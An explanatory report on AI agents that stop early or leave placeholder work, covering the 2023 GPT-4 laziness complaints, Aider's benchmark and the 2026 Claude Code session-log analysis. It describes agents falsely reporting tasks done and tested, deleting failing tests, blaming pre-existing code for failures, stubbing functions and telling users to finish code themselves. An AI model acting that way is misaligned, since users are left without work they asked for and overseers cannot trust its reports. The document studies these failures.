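# Premature completion, laziness and placeholder work by language-model agents

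## What counts as stopping early

A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and continues based on the results until it or its software ends the run. People first used agents widely for programming, and now also use them for research, office work and customer service.

Premature completion means that an agent ends its run, or declares it finished, while required work remains that it could still do. For example, the agent may leave a function empty under a comment promising the code later, write out a third of a long list, or do most of a job and report that all of it is done. Users tend to call this laziness, as they did when they complained about OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The word fits the behaviour well enough, but using it should not imply a motive.

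Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a classifier to find 6,623 reported failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. In 301 of them (4.5%), the agent had stopped, abandoned or put off the task before it was complete. The opposite complaint, that an agent kept running without making progress, came up 1,017 times. These counts don't measure how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys them. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered themselves, and the resulting ranking did not correlate with the one from Reddit.

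### How a run begins and ends

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It handles the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software turns into numbers. To carry out tasks, it needs a harness, which is the software that supplies tools, instructions and memory and runs the model in a loop.

The harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the user's instruction, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the model's next step. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads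 two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. All three now pass. The fourth response contains only a line of text reporting the fix, and the run ends.

The run ended because the agent made no tool call. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that every turn ends with a message to the user, which may be a report or a question. Control then returns to the user, and nothing in the basic loop compares the message with the instruction.

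Some harnesses also require the model to declare that it has finished. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes one signal that fires whenever the loop stops and another that fires only if the model calls a special tool to declare the task complete. When Copilot works unattended and the loop stops without that declaration, the harness inserts a message telling the model that it has not finished, and the loop starts again. In this report, the agent's finish action is its closing message or the tool call that declares completion, and the transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and results up to that point.

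Things other than the model can also end a run. The stop reasons in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, include user cancellation, a pause for human input and intervention by a safety filter. Limits on turns, tokens or money can end a run too. With a limit of two turns, Anthropic's test-fixing agent would have stopped before it edited anything.

It can be hard to tell whether the model or the harness caused an early stop. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* warns developers against adding text right after each tool result. The history then shows the user speaking after every tool call, and Claude may continue the pattern by ending its turn with an empty reply. The model appears to have stopped on its own, but the text added by the harness led it to stop.

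### Memory, effort and training

Everything in a run has to fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can consider at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models and says that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. When a long run nears the limit, the harness usually frees room through compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, so an agent can lose a requirement it was given. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts, and lowering it saves time and money.

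Training largely shapes when a model tends to stop. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good responses and adjust the model to make similar ones more likely. Each example also shows where a response ends. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program, a person or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the steps in high-reward attempts more likely. One attempt, from first step to reward, is called an episode. If the scorer misses an empty function, the attempt that contains it gets as much reward as one with working code.

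### One task, five ways to fall short

Suppose a town library asks a coding agent for a lending program and writes down ten requirements:

1. Register members.
2. Lend books.
3. Take returns.
4. Reserve books that are out.
5. Charge late fines from the library's fee table.
6. Email reminders.
7. Import the old catalogue.
8. Print a monthly report.
9. Include a help page that explains all 40 error codes.
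10. Include a test for every function.

All ten are feasible, and the agent has the tools and information for each. In one run, the program starts and every menu item is there, but the function for late fines returns zero, under a comment that reads "TODO: apply fee table". This is a placeholder, meaning a stub, comment, dummy value or elision left in place of the working content the user asked for. The librarian sees nothing wrong until someone returns an overdue book and isn't charged a fine.

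A list that breaks off is easier to spot, because anyone who scrolls down will notice. For example, an agent might write forty error codes into a program but explain only twelve on the help page, followed by "and so on".

The agent may also build seven of the ten items properly, leave out the reminders, the import and the monthly report, and then say "The lending system is complete." Each part the librarian tries works, so somebody has to check the system against the original list to find what is missing.

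Another run gets as far as lending and returns, and then the agent writes that the core is ready and asks whether it should go on. A user at the keyboard can type "yes" within seconds, but if the user left the agent running overnight, no more work gets done until morning. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a real case from a benchmark of research tasks. The model qwen3.7-max ran for four turns and about 65 seconds, sketched a hypothesis, wrote that it was stopping and added "Ready for your next instruction." It had written no experiment code, and it scored zero.

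The fifth outcome is a false report. The agent tells the librarian that it wrote tests for every function and that they all pass, but the transcript contains no test run. This is overclaiming, and researchers have since counted cases of it by comparing agents' reports with their transcripts. The user cannot detect it from the message because an honest report of success would look the same.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the behaviour "Stopping Too Early" in *SHIELDA*, a catalogue of 36 kinds of agent failure drawn from 55 earlier studies. They define it as ending a task before carrying out all the logically required steps, although nothing has explicitly failed. They attribute it to premature judgment, where the agent mistakes partial success for completion of the whole task or checks the outcome only superficially. In their example, a team of agents produces a design and halts, so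 the agents meant to build and test it never start. They suggest setting explicit completion criteria for the full task, checking against the overall state of the work, and handing over to a supervisor when it is unclear whether the task is complete.

The first half of that definition is more useful than the second because missing steps are visible in a transcript, while blaming a premature judgment means guessing at the cause. An agent might also stop because its training rewarded short runs or because a summary left out some of the requirements.

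### What does not count

An agent that works hard on the fee table but still gets the fines wrong has shown a lack of ability, and Mittal and colleagues left such cases out of their count. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, distinguish a task's feasibility, which depends on the task and its environment, from an agent's success, which also depends on the agent. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a failure in which the agent wrongly believes that it lacks a tool, and gives up the subtask or asks the user about it. This looks like inability in the transcript, but the stop was premature because the agent had the tool and the work could still be done.

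Mechanical truncation can leave the librarian with the same half-finished help page. It happens when the response reaches a token limit or fills the context window, which cuts off generation. Anthropic's interface reports each of these endings with its own code, separate from the code for a turn the model ended naturally. A developer who reads the code can tell the cases apart, but a user who sees only the page often can't.

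An agent is sometimes right to stop before finishing the task as given. Chen and colleagues describe an agent told to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. It should say so and stop, because it could only deliver eleven by inventing six. Real ambiguity can also justify stopping if a wrong guess would do damage. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a stop as justified only if the agent explicitly refuses or asks for clarification, so falling silent after part of the work does not qualify.

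Both groups tested agents on matched tasks, one feasible and one with a blocker, so that an agent could not do well by always stopping or by never stopping. The best of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Chen and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 of 64 blocked tasks but stopped properly and for the right reason in only 26. They then ran an automatic search for a harness that would produce more good stops. When the search rewarded only good stops, the chosen harness did no better on new blocked tasks in a retail setting, and the agent's successes on new feasible ones fell from 19 of 32 to 9. Each task was run only once, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that tuning an agent's stopping in only one direction can make it worse overall.

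Cheating a test is different from stopping early. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by exploiting the tests. It cites deleting a failing test as a typical shortcut. Cheating makes the work look finished to a checker, whereas an agent that only stops early may leave the test visibly failing. NIST, the US standards institute, judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, without trying to determine what the model understood.

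A placeholder can also be good work. *A-JIT* (2026) describes a programming language, Bosque, with a construct for code that somebody will fill in later, including its expected inputs and outputs. If the librarian had asked for a skeleton, a marked gap in the fines function would have been part of the request.

### One transcript, several labels

Real transcripts often fit more than one category. If the library's agent leaves the fines at zero, writes a test that expects zero, and reports all ten requirements done and tested, the run contains a placeholder, a rigged test and a false report, and it is also a premature completion. About 35% of the Reddit posts in which Mittal and colleagues found a failure described more than one kind.

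Researchers also define the categories differently. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) lists premature termination and incomplete verification as separate failures, while Zhou and colleagues treat shallow checking as a cause of stopping too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* counts stopping to ask whether to continue as premature termination. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents build whole code repositories, classifies the same behavior as "non-finish" and reserves "early termination" for runs in which the agent calls the finish action. Mittal and colleagues have one category for needless requests for permission and another for unfinished work handed back to the user, and this behavior could fit either. Two studies can therefore report quite different rates of "early stopping" for the same set of runs.

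Sorting cases by the model's intention would not make them easier to classify. *Why do models task game*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, notes that a model's written reasoning before a false report often contains no plan to deceive, just a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done."

### Who decides what "complete" means

Any count of premature completion needs a standard of completeness that does not come from the agent. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) formally defines a run as having ended prematurely if its last output fails to meet the required end conditions. This definition is only as good as those conditions, which someone has to write. The paper's example requires an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, all of which an agent could supply after very little research.

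Turn counts are a cruder standard. *NL2Repo-Bench* calls a finish premature if the repository is incomplete and the agent took fewer than 100 turns. This definition excludes an agent that spends 120 turns and then declares a half-built repository done.

*DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, uses independent programs to inspect the devices' final state. Of the failed runs, 41.7% exhausted their budget. In the other 58.3%, the agent declared the task complete, but the inspection found that it was not. This figure does not show how many runs were premature completions, because it does not separate agents that skipped a step from agents that attempted every step and got one wrong.

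Tests can also miss unfinished work. *SWE-Clar* (2026) warns its coding agents in their instructions that passing the public checks does not show that all requirements are complete. The library's list is about as easy to check as such lists get, with ten numbered items and forty error codes to count, but someone still has to decide whether a monthly report that prints only the totals meets the requirement.

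## The GPT-4 complaints of 2023 and the tests that followed

Complaints about lazy language models first became big news in late 2023. They were about GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Most came from people chatting with a model rather than running an agent, so the missing work was usually part of a single answer, often a piece of code.

### From the summer to December 8

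Some users had suspected GPT-4 of getting worse since the summer, when OpenAI replaced its March version with a June one. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, cites a study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley in which accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from about 97% to under 3% in three months. But *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, reports that the researchers tested only prime numbers, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". The March version, which had the high score, also skipped work in an answer that the critique quotes. It listed the possible divisors of 19997 and stated that none of them divides it, but showed no division.

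In November OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, and within weeks users were complaining about unfinished answers. *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) reported that users who asked for code might get a little of it and an instruction to fill in the rest. Some said ChatGPT had told them they were perfectly able to do the work themselves. In Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy*, the user Rohit Krishnan described several queries that the chatbot had refused. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, tried it himself and thought the complaints might be true. He found that the system could still do the tasks but prompted users to do the work, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

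Other users complained that answers were too long. Nagpaul found Reddit users who had asked for a short summary and received an essay, and one who had asked for three or four sentences and got ten. ChatGPT also responded that it couldn't browse the web, then seemed to reverse that answer when the user typed "yes you can".

OpenAI (2023) replied on December 8 through ChatGPT's account on X. It said it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 getting lazier, but "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It added that model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

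In later posts, OpenAI wrote that "training chat models is not a clean industrial process" and that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style, in what they refuse and in test results. It also wrote that perhaps only some prompts had got worse, in which case customers and employees might take a long time to notice, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*.

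The remark about training runs explains how a new model can unintentionally turn out lazier than the last one, but not how a model could become lazier after training. OpenAI said in its first post that it had not introduced a new model between November 11 and December 8, but the version already in use on November 11 could have been lazier than the one before it. OpenAI also did not say there whether it had changed the instructions or settings around the model. Griffin noted that OpenAI did not say whether it thought ChatGPT's behaviour had changed.

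Users raised the same puzzle under the December 8 post. One asked how a model could change when nobody had changed anything. Another wondered, half joking, whether language models get seasonal depression, since a model that imitates people and knows the date might do less in winter.

### The winter-break test

The idea is more plausible than it sounds, because a model's output depends on all the text it receives, and many providers put the current date in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). The input can therefore change each day even if the model doesn't. Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley computer scientist who had worked on the prime-number study, told CIO Dive that training text from December might be less detailed than text from May.

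Rob Lynch, who worked at the legal data company UniCourt, tested this through OpenAI's API. He paired one prompt, which asked for code to carry out a machine learning task without libraries, with two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December. He collected 477 answers under each. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December (he gave no unit), so the December answers were about 5% shorter. A t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the date made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in fewer than one in four million such experiments.

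Despite the small p-value, the difference Lynch found was small compared with the variation among answers. Assuming a standard two-sided test, Lynch's numbers imply that answers within each month had a standard deviation of about 630, three times the gap between the two months' averages. A randomly chosen December answer would be shorter than a randomly chosen answer from the other month only about 59% of the time.

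CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result. That is weak evidence against it unless their samples were large. A tester would need about 140 answers for each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% threshold. Zaharia said the difference was small enough that it "could well just be due to chance". That is hard to believe for Lynch's own sample, since 477 answers per date are enough to establish even a small gap.

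The more serious problem is that Lynch tested only one prompt with two dates. His result shows that the two system prompts led to different average response lengths on that task, but not that the season was the reason, because almost any change to a system prompt might affect the length.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that this worry is justified. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, ran six openly available models on four benchmarks, changing only the date. With the date fixed, the models produced identical text on every rerun. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, answer length changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. These are changes to individual answers in either direction, so they aren't directly comparable with Lynch's 5% shift in a mean, but they show that a date can change the length of an answer even when the task has nothing to do with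 dates.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with dates from across 2024 and found no season in which the models did better or worse. On multiple-choice questions, a given date moved the accuracy of two models in the same direction 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the one model where they compared the two, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy about as much as changing the date. They did not measure length or completeness, or test GPT-4 Turbo, so a seasonal effect on the length of its responses remains possible. Zahran and colleagues found that the month mattered in some models. January dates changed the output of one small Llama model five times as much as its median date did, while the year mattered more for two other models.

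Even if GPT-4 Turbo did write less in December, that would explain little of what users had reported, because complaints were already circulating in November. Lynch also didn't check whether the code was complete, and an answer can be 5% shorter just because it has fewer comments, with every function still in place.

### Aider's laziness benchmark

A better test came from the developer of Aider, a programming tool that sends the user's files to a model and applies the model's edits. Aider already had a benchmark of 133 small Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo was lazy on only two or three of them, the ones with the most code. So the developer built a new benchmark with larger files and described it in *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*.

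A script searched nine popular open-source Python projects and found 89 long methods (functions that belong to a class) that would work just as well outside their class. In each task, the model has to turn one of these methods into a stand-alone function. This takes little reasoning but a lot of copying, so if code is missing from the result, the model is more likely to have left it out than to have lacked the skill to write it.

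A program then checks that the file is still valid Python, that the new function contains about as many syntax elements as the old method, and that the class has shrunk by about the same amount. Comments don't count as syntax elements, so a model that writes "...include original method body..." in place of the code fails. The developer describes this as a sanity check, and it can't confirm that the new code works.

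GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the 89 tasks and left lazy comments in 12 when it used Aider's existing edit format, in which the model quotes a passage to find and then writes its replacement. The developer then had it write unified diffs, a format programmers use to exchange changes, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. The score rose to 61%, and lazy comments appeared in 4 tasks.

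The June version of GPT-4 improved by nearly as much, from 26% to 59%. It couldn't score above 72%, because 28% of the files were too large for its context window. In the old format, it passed about 36% of the tasks that fit, while Turbo passed 20% of all tasks. That is consistent with the complaint that Turbo was lazier, but the tasks that fit had smaller files and may have been easier.

The developer guesses that the format matters because a diff looks like data for a program to read, and programs that read diffs are strict. In a format closer to conversation, a model might leave the kind of informal note that one person leaves another. Models have also seen many diffs in training, and leaving out lines would have made those diffs useless.

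This guess may explain the drop in lazy comments, but it can't explain most of the increase in the score. Going from 20% to 61% means about 36 more tasks passed, while lazy comments disappeared from only 8. Other things changed along with the format. Aider's instructions told the model to rewrite whole blocks of code instead of making scattered line changes, and editing errors rose by 30% to 50% without that instruction. Aider also accepted badly formed diffs, and when the developer switched that off, editing errors on the older set of exercises rose ninefold. Much of the gain could therefore have come from Aider being able to apply more of the edits, whether or not the model had been lazy before.

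The counts of lazy comments, 12 and 4, are small but still informative. The same model, given the same tasks, left out code less often when it had to write its edits differently, so in at least some cases it could have done the work it had skipped.

The developer also used the benchmark to test remedies that users were recommending to each other. One user replied to OpenAI's post that telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" fixed the problem. Another popular trick was to promise the model a tip. One user found that this made responses longer, but a longer response doesn't necessarily contain complete code. The developer tried a prompt that combined several of these remedies, saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared truncated code. Scores went down in both formats.

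Edit formats still affect how well models work. Willison (2026) discusses newer Anthropic models that do worse than older ones with the editing tool in a harness called Pi. One suggested explanation is that Anthropic now trains its models on the editing tools in its own product, Claude Code. If so, a model that works competently in one harness can look careless in another.

### The January update

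On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview, a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. According to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), it completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly than the previous version and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". On February 4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy".

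Aider's benchmark gave the opposite result. A user of the code editor Cursor shared it on the company's forum under the title *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*. The next model in the series, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, scored 34% on the refactoring tasks, which made it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models, according to the summary in Best of AI's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding*. In May 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led on these tasks with 72.3%.

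OpenAI and Aider could both be right. OpenAI had already suggested that only some prompts were affected, and a model can become more thorough on common requests and still leave gaps when copying out a long method. Altman was also writing about ChatGPT, whereas Aider used the model through the API, with its own instructions and edit format. OpenAI gave no figures for the improvement, so outsiders couldn't check which tasks had improved.

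### What the complaints could show

Like the Reddit posts about agents, these complaints came from annoyed users, and once newspapers were writing about laziness, more people would have been looking for it. Complaints could therefore have risen suddenly even if the model's behaviour changed little or not at all. One person replying to OpenAI asked whether expectations had risen or people were now giving the model a wider range of tasks, and both are plausible. Someone who moves from short scripts to large files will run into more omissions. Aider's developer found lazy answers on about 2% of the small exercises and lazy comments on 13% of the large refactoring tasks.

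Answer length also varies by chance. Going by Lynch's numbers, two answers to the same prompt under the same date would typically differ in length by about 700, over three times the gap between his two months. A long answer in October and a short one in November were therefore almost no evidence about whether the model had changed. OpenAI also said that it tests new models with online A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time, so two people comparing their answers might have been using different models.

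Asking a model the same questions every day can sometimes reveal such differences, which a user can't detect from a few conversations. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily questions to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 through its chat interface. On six days in September 2026, the model gave a later date than usual for the end of its training data. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on those days, against 71.0 when it gave the usual date. On the one day in between when it gave the usual date, its comments also returned to their usual length. The researchers suspect that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. These results aren't evidence of what OpenAI did in 2023, but a similar daily record from that autumn would have been better evidence than Reddit threads.

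The users may still have been right that something had gone wrong, even if they were mistaken about the cause. When people complained about the quality of Claude in 2025, Anthropic found and fixed bugs but denied, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that it had made the model worse on purpose.

Aider's benchmark confirmed part of what users had said about GPT-4. On fixed tasks with an automatic check, GPT-4 Turbo put comments where code belonged, which a change in users' expectations could not have caused. But Aider's developer had chosen tasks that tended to provoke the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how common it was in everyday use. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT got worse during November, because that would require running the same test at the start and end of the month. When users complained about Claude Code in early 2026, there were session logs from before and after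 the reported decline to compare.

### What OpenAI left unexplained

Many users suspected that OpenAI had shortened the answers to save money, since long answers take more computing time. OpenAI said the effect wasn't intentional, which counts against a deliberate cut, but a measure to reduce costs could still have shortened the answers as an unintended side effect. The Decoder mentions the possibility that OpenAI had made GPT-4 Turbo cheaper through further distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a larger one. That was a guess based on weaker results in some coding tests. Short examples in fine-tuning could also have shortened the answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could check either explanation.

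OpenAI did not say what its investigation had found. In its January announcement, it treated laziness as a real fault by describing the new model as more thorough than the one before. But it did not explain the cause, describe what it had changed in training, or say how often the November model had left a task unfinished.

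## Session logs from Claude Code in early 2026

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that Claude had got worse since February, and that it ignored instructions and claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. Unlike the GPT-4 complaints, hers included an analysis of session logs, the transcripts that Claude Code saves on the user's computer.

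The logs belonged to Ben Vanik, a developer who wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was the author of the report in Laurenzo's complaint. He also posted a longer version, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis and wrote the text for him. The two documents are therefore one piece of evidence, although the complaint became much better known. VentureBeat reports that screenshots of it spread on X from April 11.

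### Fewer reads before each edit

Vanik's logs run from January 30 to April 1 and contain 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four systems-programming projects. The main measure is the number of times Claude read a file per edit, which fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.8 between February 13 and March 7, and to 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. An agent that skips the surrounding code can easily miss part of a job, but neither figure counts unfinished tasks.

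Vanik attributes the change to less thinking, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. In March, Claude Code stopped showing this text or saving it in the logs. Each block of thinking still carried an encoded signature, and in 7,146 blocks where both were available, signature length correlated at 0.97 with thinking length. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in the first ten days to 720 in late February, and was about 600 from March 12. The March estimate assumes that hiding the text did not change how the two lengths are related.

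The proposed mechanism is that a model uses its thinking to plan which files to read, catch its mistakes and decide whether to continue or stop. With little thinking, it takes the action that requires the least work, which may mean editing without reading or stopping before it has finished. This is plausible, and thinking and reading did fall at about the same time.

The baseline is weak because Claude Code deletes old logs by default, and Vanik had lost most of January's. The 72 edits to unread files in the good period made up 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 between March 8 and March 23. February's logs look incomplete too. The analysis lists 5,608 prompts from Vanik that month but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. The surviving sessions may not be typical of how Claude worked at the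 time.

The ratio can also change a lot without anyone complaining. It fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the next, a larger fall than any later one, and both weeks are in the analysis's "good" period. A developer who moves from studying a codebase to writing new code would see such a drop even if the model stayed the same. Vanik did change how he worked, going from one to three sessions at once in February to between five and more than ten, across ten projects, in early March. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in February, so the baseline, which starts on January 30, probably includes work by an older model.

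### The phrases that triggered the stop hook

The most direct figure on premature completion comes from a stop hook, a script that the harness runs when the agent tries to end its turn. Vanik's script searches Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases and, if it finds one, blocks the stop and sends a correction. For example, "Should I continue" triggers an instruction not to ask and to carry on if the task isn't done. According to the analysis, the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before that date.

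| What the hook caught | Times | Sample phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility for a failure | 73 | "not caused by my changes", "existing issue" |
| Asking permission to go on | 40 | "should I continue?", "want me to keep going?" |
| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point", "natural checkpoint" |
| Calling a gap a known limitation | 14 | "known limitation", "future work" |
| Citing the length of the session | 4 | "continue in a new session", "getting long" |

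These categories add up to 149 and the daily counts add up to 176, although the analysis gives the total as 173. The differences are too small to matter much for the argument, but they suggest nobody checked the arithmetic after Claude wrote the report.

Almost half of the categorised cases are denials of responsibility. Typically, a test fails and Claude attributes the failure to code that was already there. That can leave required work undone, since Vanik's standing instructions told Claude to fix every failure. The diagnosis can also be correct, but the script flags it either way. The categories that concern stopping itself (asking permission, stopping early and citing the session's length) come to 62 cases. The analysis does not give the number of cases in which work remained unfinished. The count also omits repeated attempts, because the script lets Claude stop if it tries again in the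 same turn.

The hook's count of zero before March 8 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the counts come from the hook's own log, which would be empty for any day before Vanik installed it. The analysis gives no installation date, but Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the hook can't have existed before the behaviour it catches. The same analysis lists six occasions before March 8 on which he had to correct Claude for dodging responsibility, and 13 afterwards.

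The weeks just before March 8 make a sudden change in behaviour even less plausible. Between February 13 and March 7, Claude made about 14,400 edits, almost as many as in the following period, and it was already reading much less before each one. At the later rate, those edits would have triggered the hook about 140 times. Thinking didn't drop on March 8 either. Its estimated median length was about 560 characters in the first five days of March and about 600 after March 12. The most likely explanation for the jump from zero to ten hook triggers a day is that Vanik switched the hook on.

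The messages themselves are still some evidence. Claude repeatedly ended its turn in the middle of Vanik's work with a remark about a good stopping point. Other developers recognised the phrases when he shared the script on Hacker News. One said Claude kept telling him to go to bed, and another had received similar advice at 2 p.m. on a Thursday. A third said the habit of dismissing failures as old ones had been around for a long time.

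### Anthropic's explanations

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and repeated his answer on Hacker News (as bcherny). He wrote that hiding the thinking changed only the display, not how much the model thought. He added that Claude's analysis of the logs may not have accounted for thinking that took place but was missing from them.

That is a fair warning about the March logs, but it can't explain the fall in February. The logs contained all of the thinking until March 4, and its median length had dropped by two-thirds by then. Cherny pointed to two other changes for that period. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on February 9, it made adaptive thinking the default, so the model decides how long to think. On March 3 it lowered the default reasoning effort to medium, which it considered the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users.

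Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that, with adaptive thinking, Claude judges the complexity of each request and may answer a simple one without thinking first. A misjudgment could matter a great deal in a long session, where a step that looks routine may depend on a requirement from an hour earlier. In a later reply, Cherny described five transcripts from another user, all from sessions run at high effort. Claude had invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, on turns with no thinking, while the turns with deep thinking were correct. He recommended switching adaptive thinking off until Anthropic had investigated. The user did so and reported similarly poor results, but someone else in the same discussion said that switching it off made a huge difference.

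On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in the company's products and rules out a fault in the underlying API.

Anthropic says it lowered the default effort from high to medium on March 4 to shorten waits so long that the program looked frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog inside the product, and most users kept it. Some didn't notice the change, and one developer on Hacker News learned of it only after losing about a day to poor output. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

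On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. Claude Code was supposed to clear old thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because resuming a long session is expensive. Instead, it cleared old thinking on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 and described it as a corner case, but it would have been common for some people. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spends more time in such resumed sessions than in new ones.

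The third change was a line Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 to make Opus 4.7, a wordy new model, more concise. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One evaluation showed that the new line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it on April 20.

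Willison took the findings to mean that the harness was at fault, not the models. The post-mortem doesn't establish this for premature completion. It explains why Claude seemed less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive, as users had complained, but it doesn't mention agents that stop early or ask whether to continue. It also gives no figures for how the effort setting or the bug affected the share of tasks that Claude finished.

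### Lining up the dates

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What Vanik's logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | 5.2 reads per edit that week, 2.8 the next |
| March 4 | Default effort falls from high to medium | 2.5 reads per edit that week, 3.2 the week before |
| March 5 to 12 | Thinking disappears from display and logs | First hook firings on March 8 |
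| March 26 | Bug starts deleting earlier reasoning | Hook counts end on March 25, other data on April 1 |
| April 7 | Default effort returns to high | No data |
| April 16 to 20 | Word limits in the system prompt | No data |

The word limits came two weeks after the logs ended, so they can't explain anything in the logs. The bug started a day after the last of the hook's 173 counted firings, so it can't explain those either, but it may have made the final week worse. Vanik interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls between March 24 and April 1, up from 5.9 in the previous period.

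That leaves the lower default effort, which probably didn't affect Vanik much. In the Hacker News thread where Cherny had replied, Vanik wrote that he was running at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off, so a new default should have made no difference to his main sessions. Consistent with this, the estimated length of thinking didn't fall after March 4. Subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job, may be an exception. They made 26% of his requests in March, and another user in the thread said that users couldn't control subagents' effort. InfoQ (2026) reports a related complaint on Reddit that Claude Code was handing more tasks to the cheaper model Haiku, which the post-mortem doesn't address.

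None of the three causes can explain why most of the drop in Vanik's reads per edit happened in February. Adaptive thinking fits the dates best, and Cherny had said it would have affected the depth of thinking, but the post-mortem leaves it out. Vanik doesn't say when he turned it off, so it may still have been on in February. But it arrived together with a new model, Opus 4.6, and his logs can't separate the effects of the two.

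A cause inside Claude Code also wouldn't explain every complaint. On Hacker News, one developer reported the same decline when using Opus 4.6 through GitHub's Copilot, and another reported it when using a harness called Pi. These are anecdotes, and both people had presumably heard about the problems elsewhere, but if they are right, the model contributed as well.

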